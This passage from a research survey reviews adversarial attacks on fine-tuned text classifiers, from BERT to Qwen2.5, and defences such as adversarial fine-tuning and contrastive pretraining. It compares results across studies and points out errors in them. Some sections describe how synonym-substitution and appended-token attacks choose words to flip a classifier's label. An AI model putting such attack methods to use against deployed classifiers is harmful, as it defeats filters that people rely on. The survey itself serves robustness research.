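With $\alpha = 0$, RIFT reduces to adversarial fine-tuning. On IMDB, increasing $\alpha$ to 0.1 raised BERT's accuracy from 74.8% to 77.2% under the Genetic attack and from 68.3% to 70.1% under PWWS. At 0.3, accuracy fell to 76.2% and 69.5%, presumably because the training objective then put too much weight on matching the pretrained model. The best value on SNLI was 0.7. Clean accuracy also rose slightly on both datasets.

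Restricting the matching to one label also matters. When Dong and colleagues removed that restriction, BERT on IMDB still gained about a point over adversarial fine-tuning, but the benefit mostly disappeared on SNLI. RoBERTa scored 82.5% and 79.4% there, no better than the 82.6% and 79.9% it scored without the third term.

RIFT adds between 0.9 and 3.2 points to adversarial fine-tuning across both models, datasets and attacks. The smallest gain, for RoBERTa on SNLI, is about as large as the variation between training runs. Adversarial fine-tuning itself adds 18 to 60 points. Either forgetting what was learned in pretraining does little harm to an adversarially trained model, or RIFT recovers only a small part of what is lost. The second is still possible because MVP, which preserves pretraining by having the model fill in a blank, gained more from adversarial training than ordinary fine-tuning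 did on three of four datasets.

### Defences that do not have the attacker's list

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, no defence could use the attacker's synonyms. The attacks took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, while defences that needed a synonym list built one from ordinary GloVe vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also had an entry in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms.

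The underlying model was always BERT. On IMDB the attacker could change at most 10% of the words. The table gives accuracy in percent for the undefended model and eight of the defences.

| Defence | AG News clean | AG News TextFooler | AG News BERT-Attack | IMDB clean | IMDB TextFooler | IMDB BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added to the data | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
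| PGD (altered vectors) | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB (altered vectors) | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ (altered vectors) | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
| DNE (synonym regions) | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC (synonym regions) | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER (pooled predictions) | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
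| RanMASK (pooled predictions) | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

With ASCC, BERT reached 74.8% accuracy under the Genetic attack on IMDB in Dong and colleagues' test, but it reaches only 19.4% here under TextFooler. Part of the difference comes from which synonyms the defense uses. On AG News, giving ASCC the attacker's synonyms raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 28.2% to 39.0%, and doing the same for SAFER raised it from 31.8% to 46.6%. But 39.0% is still far below ASCC's results against the Genetic attack, so differences between the attacks and datasets must also matter.

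FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own method, has the highest accuracy under TextFooler on both datasets and needs no synonym list. FreeLB, an earlier method of training on altered vectors, takes several gradient steps to shift a text's vectors, then shortens the shift if it exceeds a small limit, usually 0.01. FreeLB++ differs only in removing this limit. Each step has a fixed length $a$, so $k$ steps can shift the vectors by at most $ka$.

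The limit on the shift matters because a real synonym can be much further away than 0.01. With plain PGD on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with a limit of 0.01, 43.6% with 0.1 and 45.2% with no limit. The small limits came from work that altered vectors mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, and they partly explain the weak results of PGD and FreeLB in the table. Longer shifts do not always help, since FreeLB++ was most robust on AG News at about 30 steps and got worse beyond that. Li and colleagues suggest that the shifted inputs by then no longer resemble the original texts.

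FreeLB++'s advantage also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it is slightly worse than FreeLB and about 8 points behind RanMASK. Training with FreeLB++ is also slow because each step requires another forward and backward pass through BERT, so 30 steps multiply the computation for a batch by roughly 30.

Unlike Dong and colleagues' models, which lost accuracy on unattacked text, FreeLB++ is more accurate on such text than undefended BERT on both datasets. It still misclassifies about half of the attacked texts.

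### Training on freshly attacked texts

Yoo and Qi trained on real word sequences instead of shifted vectors. The model makes one pass through the ordinary data and then three passes, for each of which A2T, their fast attack, produces new altered texts. They tested the trained model against A2T and four attacks it had not trained on. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after this training, in percent.

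| Attack | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, IMDB | BERT, MR | RoBERTa, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9 / 12.7 | 34.3 / 12.4 | 20.9 / 13.2 | 18.6 / 12.1 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 / 66.0 | 95.2 / 82.4 | 91.6 / 90.6 | 94.4 / 91.0 |
| BAE | 60.5 / 46.7 | 65.5 / 56.8 | 52.6 / 51.5 | 56.4 / 54.7 |
| PWWS | 87.5 / 70.9 | 96.6 / 84.4 | 82.1 / 80.4 | 83.8 / 81.9 |
| PSO | 43.8 / 16.5 | 34.8 / 12.9 | 81.6 / 73.2 | 88.0 / 81.6 |

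On IMDB, adversarial training also protects against all four unseen attacks, including PWWS and PSO, which take their synonyms from different databases. On the short MR sentences, most of the gains against unseen attacks are only 1 to 3 points. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeds slightly more often against the adversarially trained BERT than against the standard one (57.9% against 55.9%).

RoBERTa is more vulnerable than BERT to TextFooler and PWWS both before and after adversarial training, which also differs from Dong and colleagues' IMDB results.

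Clean accuracy rose slightly on IMDB, from 94.0% to 94.5% for BERT and from 95.3% to 95.6% for RoBERTa. The effect on clean accuracy seems to depend on the quality of the replacements. When Yoo and Qi took candidates from BERT's masked language model instead of counter-fitted vectors, clean accuracy fell for both models on all four datasets. They suspect that many of those replacements change the meaning of the text, which would mean the model trains on wrong labels.

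Some of the benefit on IMDB may come from more varied training data. SSMBA, which masks words and has a language model refill them without looking for classifier errors, cut A2T's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 29.5% on IMDB but had almost no effect on MR.

The adversarially trained BERT looked much more robust on previously altered texts than under direct attack. Yoo and Qi collected IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the undefended BERT, and the trained model classified 94.0% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, it succeeded 66.0% of the time.

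Whether examples are fixed or fresh also matters in training. In an early experiment, Jin and colleagues trained BERT on a fixed set of attacked texts, with little or no lasting benefit. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, compared fixed and fresh examples on AG News, using a fast attack of their own. TextFooler succeeded against undefended BERT on 87.6% of articles. Training on examples generated in advance lowered the rate to 59.4%, and training on examples generated anew for each batch lowered it to 25.1%. The gap between the two methods was smaller under PWWS (42.0% against 26.1%).

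Generating new adversarial examples during training takes time. A2T needed 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, a third of TextFooler's time. At that speed, attacking a fifth of Yoo and Qi's 20,000 training reviews would take nearly seven hours per pass, though they shortened this by limiting the attack to 200 queries per text during training. In their test, attacking 20% of the training data gave a more robust model than attacking a larger share. RIFT, which searches among vectors, took about 10 hours to train on IMDB and about 40 hours on SNLI, using an Nvidia A100 processor.

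### Altered words or altered vectors

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compares altering the words in training text with altering the vectors that represent them, using sentiment classification. Altering the words, whether before or during training, gave better robustness, while altering the vectors gave better accuracy on ordinary text.

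The second finding fits Li and colleagues' results, where PGD and FreeLB raise clean accuracy slightly and adding attacked texts to the training data lowers it slightly. The first fits only partly, because under TextFooler, adding attacked texts works better than PGD and FreeLB on AG News but worse on IMDB, and worse than FreeLB++ on both. Altinisik and colleagues tested basic vector methods that limit how far the vectors can shift, and expect improved variants to do better. The ranking therefore seems to depend more on how far the search for damaging inputs goes than on whether it alters words or vectors.

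They also separate two kinds of loss for altered vectors. One asks the model to give the shifted input the correct label. The other asks it to give the shifted input the same answer as the original, as the second term of Dong and colleagues' loss does. A one-variable regression, $y = \theta x$, illustrates the effect of the second kind. Ordinary least squares gives the first slope below, and adding a penalty of weight $\beta$ on the change in output under a fixed shift $\delta$ gives the second:

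$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2 + \beta\delta^2)}.$$

The penalty always makes the slope smaller, so the output reacts less to every change in the input, including changes that should matter. If all the points have $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, and $\delta = 0.3$, the slope falls from 0.50 to 0.46 with $\beta = 1$, the weight Altinisik and colleagues use, and to 0.26 with $\beta = 10$, the weight Dong and colleagues used on IMDB. A deep network is more flexible than a line and may not respond this way, but the example shows how robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict.

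### Perturbations during pretraining

All of these methods start after pretraining has finished. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) altered the input vectors during pretraining. Their method, ALUM, adds a penalty to BERT's task of filling in hidden words. The model is penalized if its guesses change when the input vectors are shifted slightly, and one gradient step is used to choose the shift that will change the guesses most. They prefer this penalty to requiring the original word because several words may fit a gap equally well.

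Liu and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia for 500,000 ordinary steps and then another 500,000 with the penalty, which took 10 days on 16 graphics processors. For comparison, they trained a second BERT for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as long. The tests included ANLI, a set of entailment problems that people wrote to fool earlier models, and Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences to reading passages.

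Changing the pretraining task helped more than spending the same time on additional ordinary pretraining. On ANLI, accuracy was 47.4% for standard BERT, 47.8% with the longer ordinary pretraining and 50.1% with ALUM. On the harder version of Adversarial SQuAD, the F1 scores, which measure overlap with the right answer, were 54.0, 56.2 and 60.4 in the same order. Accuracy on ordinary entailment problems also rose, from 84.5% to 85.8%. Continuing RoBERTa-large's pretraining with ALUM raised its ANLI accuracy from 49.7% to 57.0%.

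None of these tests is a word-substitution attack. They use fixed examples that nobody tailored to the model under test, and many are hard because of the reasoning they require. ALUM's results make it plausible that adversarial pretraining would help against synonym substitution, but Liu and colleagues did not measure that.

Meng and colleagues used a smaller intervention. They trained the pretrained BERT further on unlabelled text before fine-tuning it. In this extra stage, called contrastive learning, the model learns to give a text and an altered copy of it similar vectors, and to keep the vectors of different texts apart.

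The attack makes the altered copies as difficult as it can. It first computes which direction of change in the text's vector would raise the contrastive loss fastest. It then picks the word with the most influence on that loss and uses BERT to generate replacements, rejecting those too far from the original word in counter-fitted space. From the rest, it chooses the one that moves the text's vector furthest in the computed direction, then repeats the process on another word. The attack needs no labels because it only has to separate a text from its own copy.

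The table gives attack success rates in percent. The back-translation row uses copies machine-translated into another language and back. DBpedia contains Wikipedia texts, which differ from both news articles and film reviews.

| Extra stage before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | AG News TextFooler | AG News PWWS | IMDB TextFooler | IMDB PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 87.6 | 63.6 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
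| Back-translated copies | Ordinary | 84.6 | 63.1 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Attacked copies, DBpedia texts | Ordinary | 84.0 | 60.4 | 95.7 | 94.5 |
| Attacked copies, the task's own texts | Ordinary | 80.7 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| None | Adversarial | 25.1 | 26.1 | 75.3 | 79.1 |
| Attacked copies, the task's own texts | Adversarial | 23.5 | 24.7 | 74.4 | 77.6 |

The extra stage lowers the attacks' success rate by 7 to 11 points when it uses the task's own texts without labels, with no loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning lowers the success rate by 20 to 62 points, and adding the extra stage to it lowers the rate by only 1 or 2 points more.

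Meng and colleagues also measured the distance between the attacked texts and the originals in BERT's vector space. On AG News, the average distance was 2.4 after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.8 when the extra stage was added, and 0.7 after adversarial fine-tuning, with or without the extra stage. This supports the idea that a classifier resists substitutions when it gives synonyms similar vectors in context. It also explains why the benefits of the two methods don't add together, since adversarial fine-tuning already brings the vectors closer than the extra stage does.

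With DBpedia texts, the extra stage lowered the success rate by only 3 to 5 points, even though DBpedia is several times larger than either task's own data. Meng and colleagues expect much larger collections of general text to do better, but they lacked the computing power to try.

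## Synonym attacks on fine-tuned models from 60 million to 13 billion parameters

The encoders discussed so far have at most about 355 million parameters, and comparisons between them usually change the pretraining or the architecture along with the size. To isolate size, researchers need families of models that share a design and a pretraining method. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned 13 models from three such families and ran the same synonym attack on all of them. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who tested every combination of substitutions against BERT.)

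Yang and colleagues used five versions of Google's T5, with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. T5 has an encoder that processes the text and a decoder that generates an answer. They also used six OPT models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion. OPT and Llama, both from Meta, have only a decoder, which predicts each word from the words before it. Each classifier receives the text with a short prompt, such as "Choose the sentiment of this review?", and is trained to produce the label as a word.

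Yang and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to save memory. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to them. A layer with a frozen weight matrix $W$ computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows. If $W$ is 4,096 × 4,096 and $B$ has 8 columns, training adjusts 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million.

The five datasets, all used in earlier experiments, are IMDB and SST-2 for sentiment, MRPC for paraphrases, and AG News and DBpedia for topics. Yang and colleagues report clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, success rate, and replacement rate, which is the share of words the attack changes.

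### A gradient-guided attack

The attack is white-box and adapts a method that Meng and Wattenhofer published in 2020. It resembles the attack Meng and colleagues used to make altered copies for contrastive learning.

The attack first computes how the loss on the right answer changes with each word's vector (the gradient). If the model's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the attack averages their gradients. It then picks an influential word and collects possible replacements using DeepFool, an algorithm from image classification that estimates the smallest change needed to cross a decision boundary. It drops any replacement whose vector is too far from the original word's.

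Next, it puts each remaining candidate into the text and measures how far the text's vector moves in the direction that raises the loss. If $v$ is the gradient and $r_j$ the shift that candidate $j$ causes, the attack chooses the candidate with the largest

$$\frac{|r_j \cdot v|}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose $v = (3, 4)$. A candidate that shifts the text's vector by (0.2, 0.1) scores 0.2, and one that shifts it by (0.5, −0.3) scores 0.06. The second moves the vector more than twice as far, but most of that shift doesn't affect the loss, so the attack chooses the first. As published, the formula would also give a high score to a large shift in the wrong direction, which lowers the loss. The attack then repeats the procedure on the altered text for a set number of rounds.

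Yang and colleagues describe no sentence encoder, part-of-speech check or cap on the share of words changed, and they don't give the similarity threshold. The substitutions can produce poor text, as in one example against T5, where "Waitress messed up 2 orders" became "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders".

### Success rates by size

The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
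|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-60M | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5-220M | 94.6 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| T5-770M | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5-3B | 64.4 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| T5-11B | 66.0 or 47.5 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| OPT-125M | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OPT-350M | 19.2 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
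| OPT-2.7B | 16.8 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 16.4 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| OPT-13B | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama-7B | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama-13B | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

Two of the attack success rates for T5-11B need explaining. For AG News, the paper prints 15.3%, which is 100% minus the accuracy under attack and so counts articles the model had already misclassified. The attack lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 84.7%, which is a success rate of $1 - 84.7/92.1$, or 8.1%. For IMDB, the main results give 66.0%. A later comparison assigns the same row of figures to Flan-T5-11B, a variant with extra training, and gives 47.5% for T5-11B, so one of the two tables must be mislabelled.

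The effect of model size is clearest for T5 on topic classification. The attack success rate falls with each increase in size on both AG News and DBpedia, and on AG News it drops from 58.1% for the smallest model to 8.1% for the largest. OPT improves much less. On IMDB, a hundredfold increase in parameters cuts the attack success rate by about a third, from 23.0% to 15.0%. The rate for Llama stays near 13%, but its two sizes differ by less than a factor of two, so they provide little evidence about scale.

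T5 does not follow this pattern on SST-2 and MRPC. On SST-2, the attack success rate against T5 rises to 94.0% at 770 million parameters, then falls to 76.7%, slightly above the rate for the smallest model. On MRPC, it instead falls to its lowest value at 770 million parameters and rises to 92.0% at 11 billion. OPT becomes steadily more robust on SST-2 up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 13-billion-parameter model is the most vulnerable in the family.

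Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model's gradients identify influential words more precisely, which would help the attacker and offset some of the benefit of size. They don't test this, and uneven training could also explain the reversals. T5-770M scored only 87.4% on unaltered SST-2 sentences, compared with 90.8% for T5-60M, and OPT-2.7B scored 5 points below OPT-1.3B. The paper gives one result per model, with no repeated training runs, so a difference between two neighbouring sizes is weak evidence that size matters. The long, steady decline for T5 on topic classification is harder to attribute to chance.

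### Whether the attack is equally strong on each family

On IMDB, model family affects the attack's success rate more than size does. The attack succeeds on 23.0% of reviews against OPT-125M and on at least 47.5% against T5-11B, which has 88 times as many parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models resist synonym attacks better than encoder-decoder models.

The topic classification results don't fit this conclusion. On DBpedia, attacks succeed less often against the two largest T5 models than against any OPT or Llama model, and on AG News they succeed least often against T5-11B. OPT and Llama are consistently more robust only on the three tasks with two labels.

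The attack also changes far more words when it targets T5. The table gives the range of replacement rates within each family, in percent.

| Family | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 7.2–14.1 | 14.3–20.4 | 7.2–12.0 | 17.4–18.7 | 11.9–17.2 |
| OPT | 3.1–6.7 | 4.8–7.3 | 3.3–5.8 | 7.6–9.4 | 3.1–6.4 |
| Llama | 8.2–8.8 | 8.8–9.2 | 6.4–7.4 | 8.4–8.6 | 8.8–9.1 |

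For an average IMDB review of 279 words, the replacement rate amounts to about 37 changed words for T5-11B, 19 for OPT-13B and 10 for OPT-125M. Yang and colleagues define this rate as the amount of change needed to alter the prediction. By that definition, T5 would often be the hardest family to fool, but the attack success rates against it on the two-label tasks suggest the opposite.

More likely, the attack stops earlier on OPT or finds fewer usable replacements. If the averages include failed attacks, most OPT texts stayed nearly intact even though almost all their words were still available to replace. If the averages cover only successful attacks, the attack on OPT rarely succeeded when it needed many changes. Either way, the texts weren't altered equally across model families. A fair test would compare success rates after the same number of replacements, which the paper doesn't report.

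Other experiments also make OPT's low rates look suspicious. OPT-125M is about the size of BERT-base. TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients, defeated BERT on 85.0% of IMDB reviews in the 2019 test, while a white-box attack defeated OPT-125M on only 23.0%. It would be surprising if OPT-125M were really that much more robust. GPT-2, which is decoder-only like OPT, kept less accuracy than RoBERTa under TextFooler on AG News in the experiments by Raman and colleagues.

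This problem affects comparisons within a model family less. On IMDB, the share of words replaced rises from 3.7% for the smallest OPT model to 6.7% for the largest, while the attack's success rate falls. A weaker attack on larger models therefore doesn't explain the trend.

### LoRA, precision, output layers and instruction tuning

Because nearly all the models used LoRA and 8-bit weights, Yang and colleagues checked whether these choices affected the results. On IMDB, LoRA changed the attack success rate by less than half a point for each of the three models tested. Switching between 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights changed it by less than 2 points for T5-770M and less than 1 point for OPT-1.3B. These ways of saving memory seem to reduce robustness little, if at all, at least on a task with 25,000 training reviews.

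The way OPT produces a label matters more, but mainly in small models. Yang and colleagues compared the prompted version, which picks a label word from the whole vocabulary, with one that has a separate output layer for the two labels, which they call a classification head.

| OPT on IMDB | Clean, label word, % | Clean, head, % | Success rate, label word, % | Success rate, head, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
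| 125M | 86.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| 350M | 85.6 | 91.5 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| 1.3B | 92.3 | 93.2 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| 2.7B | 92.0 | 93.7 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| 6.7B | 94.1 | 94.2 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| 13B | 94.3 | 94.3 | 15.0 | 16.4 |

With a new output network, the two smallest OPT models are more accurate on ordinary reviews but 8 points easier to attack than without one. This agrees with Raman and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa is more robust when it fills in a blank than when it uses a new output network. For OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters or more, the difference is at most 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues think that DeepFool finds the most damaging direction more easily when the final layer has only two outputs. If so, part of the gap comes from a stronger attack rather than a weaker classifier.

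Yang and colleagues also compared T5 with Flan-T5, which Google trained further on instructions for more than a thousand tasks. On IMDB, the attack succeeded more often against Flan-T5 at four of the five sizes. At 3 billion parameters, the success rates were 74.9% for Flan-T5 and 64.4% for T5. They suspect that Flan-T5 had already trained on data similar to IMDB and relied more on a few telling words, which an attacker could then find and replace. If they are right, more training before fine-tuning can make a classifier easier to attack.

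### Ten models on bias detection

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested that possibility more directly, using TextFooler and A2T. Its ten models range from BERT-base to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The three tasks are detecting gender bias, political bias and hate speech, each with two labels and 1,000 test texts.

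In the first version of the experiment, every model was fine-tuned on only 600 examples for each task. The small training sets kept accuracy on unaltered text between 65% and 83%. In the second version, each model was trained on 12,000 examples from one of the other two tasks before the same 600.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the three tasks. The last two columns are also averaged over the two attacks. The three largest models were tuned with LoRA, and the others with full fine-tuning.

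| Model | Parameters | A2T | TextFooler | Both attacks | Both, after related training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 34.5 | 58.6 | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 37.4 | 61.0 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 28.6 | 54.3 | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 28.3 | 53.0 | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-2 | 117M | 30.0 | 57.8 | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 27.2 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 45.3 |
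| GPT-2 large | 762M | 31.6 | 56.9 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (LoRA) | 1.5B | 35.9 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2B | 40.5 | 71.4 | 55.9 | 56.6 |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7B | 35.9 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 48.8 |

Turbal and colleagues write that, without the related training, vulnerability fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa. Their figures show the opposite for BERT: attacks succeeded on average 46.5% of the time against the base model and 49.2% against the large one. The RoBERTa models differ by less than a percentage point. Turbal and colleagues also write that vulnerability rose with size in GPT-2, but the middle-sized model is the most robust of the three versions without LoRA. With about 750 correctly classified texts per task, sampling error alone could explain most of these gaps, so the results show no clear benefit or harm from size.

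The three models with more than a billion parameters are the easiest to attack, but they are also the only ones tuned with LoRA. Either size or tuning could explain why GPT-2 XL's rate is 5 points higher than GPT-2 large's. Yang and colleagues found no effect of LoRA on IMDB, but 600 examples may be too few to train the added matrices equally well.

Extra training on a related task usually made the models more vulnerable. The attacks' success rate rose in 88 of the 120 combinations of model, attack and pair of tasks. For GPT-2 on gender bias, accuracy on ordinary texts improved from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attacks' average success rate also rose, from 39.7% to 47.8%.

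The effect was smaller in larger models. The average rise was about 6 points for BERT-base and less than 2 for BERT-large, and about 8 points for the smaller RoBERTa model and 4 for the larger. GPT-2 large rose by less than a point, compared with almost 5 for the smallest GPT-2. Turbal and colleagues suggest that the model may learn shortcuts from the first task or forget useful parts of its pretraining. They didn't test either explanation, but both would fit the Flan-T5 result. The benefit of pretraining on unlabelled text therefore may not extend to earlier training on labelled tasks.

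They also tried adversarial training. They trained BERT on the three tasks in turn, with and without altered texts as 10% of the training data, and attacked it with A2T after the last task. Adding the altered texts lowered the attack's success rate from 33.1% to 26.4% on gender bias and from 29.7% to 28.2% on political bias, but raised it from 21.6% to 25.3% on hate speech.

This mixed result is hard to rely on because the detailed figures contain errors. BERT's reported accuracy under TextFooler is exactly 23.83 points below its accuracy under A2T in all six measurements without adversarial training. Separate attacks would be very unlikely to produce the same difference six times. Many of the reported TextFooler success rates are also inconsistent with the accuracies beside them, and the TextFooler results for GPT-2 large are identical with and without adversarial training. These figures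 can't support Turbal and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit more from adversarial training.

### Gemma and Qwen2.5 classifiers

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, compared a small LSTM trained from scratch, BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of generative models. They fine-tuned Gemma with QLoRA, which combines LoRA with 4-bit weights. The four tasks were to recognise news from hyperpartisan sources, sentences containing propaganda, false claims and rumours.

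They ran eight attacks, six of which mainly replace words, and scored each altered text as

$$\text{label changed (0 or 1)} \times \text{similarity of meaning} \times \text{similarity of spelling}.$$

An attack that changes every label but garbles the texts therefore scores low. The table gives the average score of the most successful attack, so a lower score is better for the classifier. The first number in each cell covers only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly identified and that the attacker tries to get labelled as credible. The second covers all texts and any change of label.

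| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.45 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| False claims | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.39 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.21 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer, larger models are usually more vulnerable than BERT. On the first measure, BERT is the most robust model on three of the four tasks, and the best attack on false claims scores 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. But when the attacker may change any label, Gemma 7B does better than BERT on hyperpartisan news and propaganda, worse on false claims and about the same on rumours.

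The first measure also depends on how readily a classifier labels a text credible. When PWWS attacked all the news articles, it changed the label of 82% for both BERT and Gemma 2B. When it attacked only hyperpartisan articles, it succeeded on 64% for BERT and 97% for Gemma 2B. Spammers and propagandists want harmful text to pass as credible, so BERT may still be the safer filter. But the difference seems to come partly from each model's threshold for labeling a text credible, which a developer could adjust, and not only from its sensitivity to synonyms.

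Evidence from exam-style questions is similarly mixed. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) ran the BAE attack on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones in the same family. In several runs, an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model lost much more accuracy than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. But these attacks were designed to affect some models more than others, so they are not a neutral test of size.

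In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Their attacks use only the classifier's final label and can query it up to 100 times per text. PivotAttack, their own method, looks for a small set of words that keeps the label stable while the other words change. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it chose "great" and "character". It then replaces these words with counter-fitted neighbours and picks the altered text closest in meaning to the original.

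The table gives PivotAttack's success rates in percent. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, and Yahoo is a topic task.

| Model | Yelp | Amazon | MR | SST-2 | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16.8 | 18.6 | 50.6 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| DistilBERT | 8.6 | 11.7 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 37.1 |
| BERT | 9.7 | 15.5 | 47.5 | 30.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 3.9 | 6.5 | 32.1 | 29.6 | 46.2 |

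Qwen2.5 resists PivotAttack best on all four sentiment datasets, by a wide margin on the longer Yelp and Amazon reviews, but on Yahoo it is the easiest of the four models to fool. The seven other attacks also succeeded more often against Qwen2.5 than against BERT on Yahoo, so the reversal isn't specific to PivotAttack. On SST-2, the order of these two models depends on the attack, and five of the eight attacks succeeded more often against Qwen2.5. DistilBERT is smaller than BERT but harder to fool on four of the five datasets, and on MR it nearly matches Qwen2.5.

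The attacks on Yelp were limited to 100 queries per review, too few to test each word of a typical review even once, so their low success rates don't show that these classifiers are safe. In the 2019 test, TextFooler used about eight times as many queries per review and fooled BERT on nearly all the reviews.

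## Model size combined with adversarial training in Pythia and Qwen2.5

The tests of synonym attacks on models of different sizes gave mixed results on whether scale helps, and few of those models had any adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues varied model size, the attacker's effort and the amount of adversarial training together. However, their attacks leave the original text intact instead of swapping in synonyms, and append a short string of tokens (the words, word pieces and symbols that a model reads) chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label.

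### Appended tokens and synonyms

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the main attack in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 study as versions of one idea, a guided search over changes to individual words or tokens. Adversarial training solves the same min-max problem for word substitutions as for the study's main attack, with a different set $B(x)$ of permitted alterations. The results most likely to carry over to synonym substitution are therefore those about how many attacked examples a model of a given size needs and how much computation they take.

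The success rates themselves are less likely to carry over to synonym attacks. An appended string is usually gibberish and always in the same place, so a classifier can learn to ignore the end of the text. It can't do that with synonyms, which may appear anywhere and replace the words that indicate the label. A synonym attacker also has only a short list of candidates for each word, while an attacker who appends tokens can use most of the model's vocabulary, so more searching should stop helping sooner with synonyms.

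Appended strings seldom change the correct label. For example, a spam email followed by a few unrelated tokens is still spam. Attack success rates therefore need less correction for altered meaning than they do with synonym substitution.

### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of generative models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a set of open models built for comparing sizes, all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. The versions in the study have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. The Qwen2.5 models have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, but Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only those up to 7 billion.

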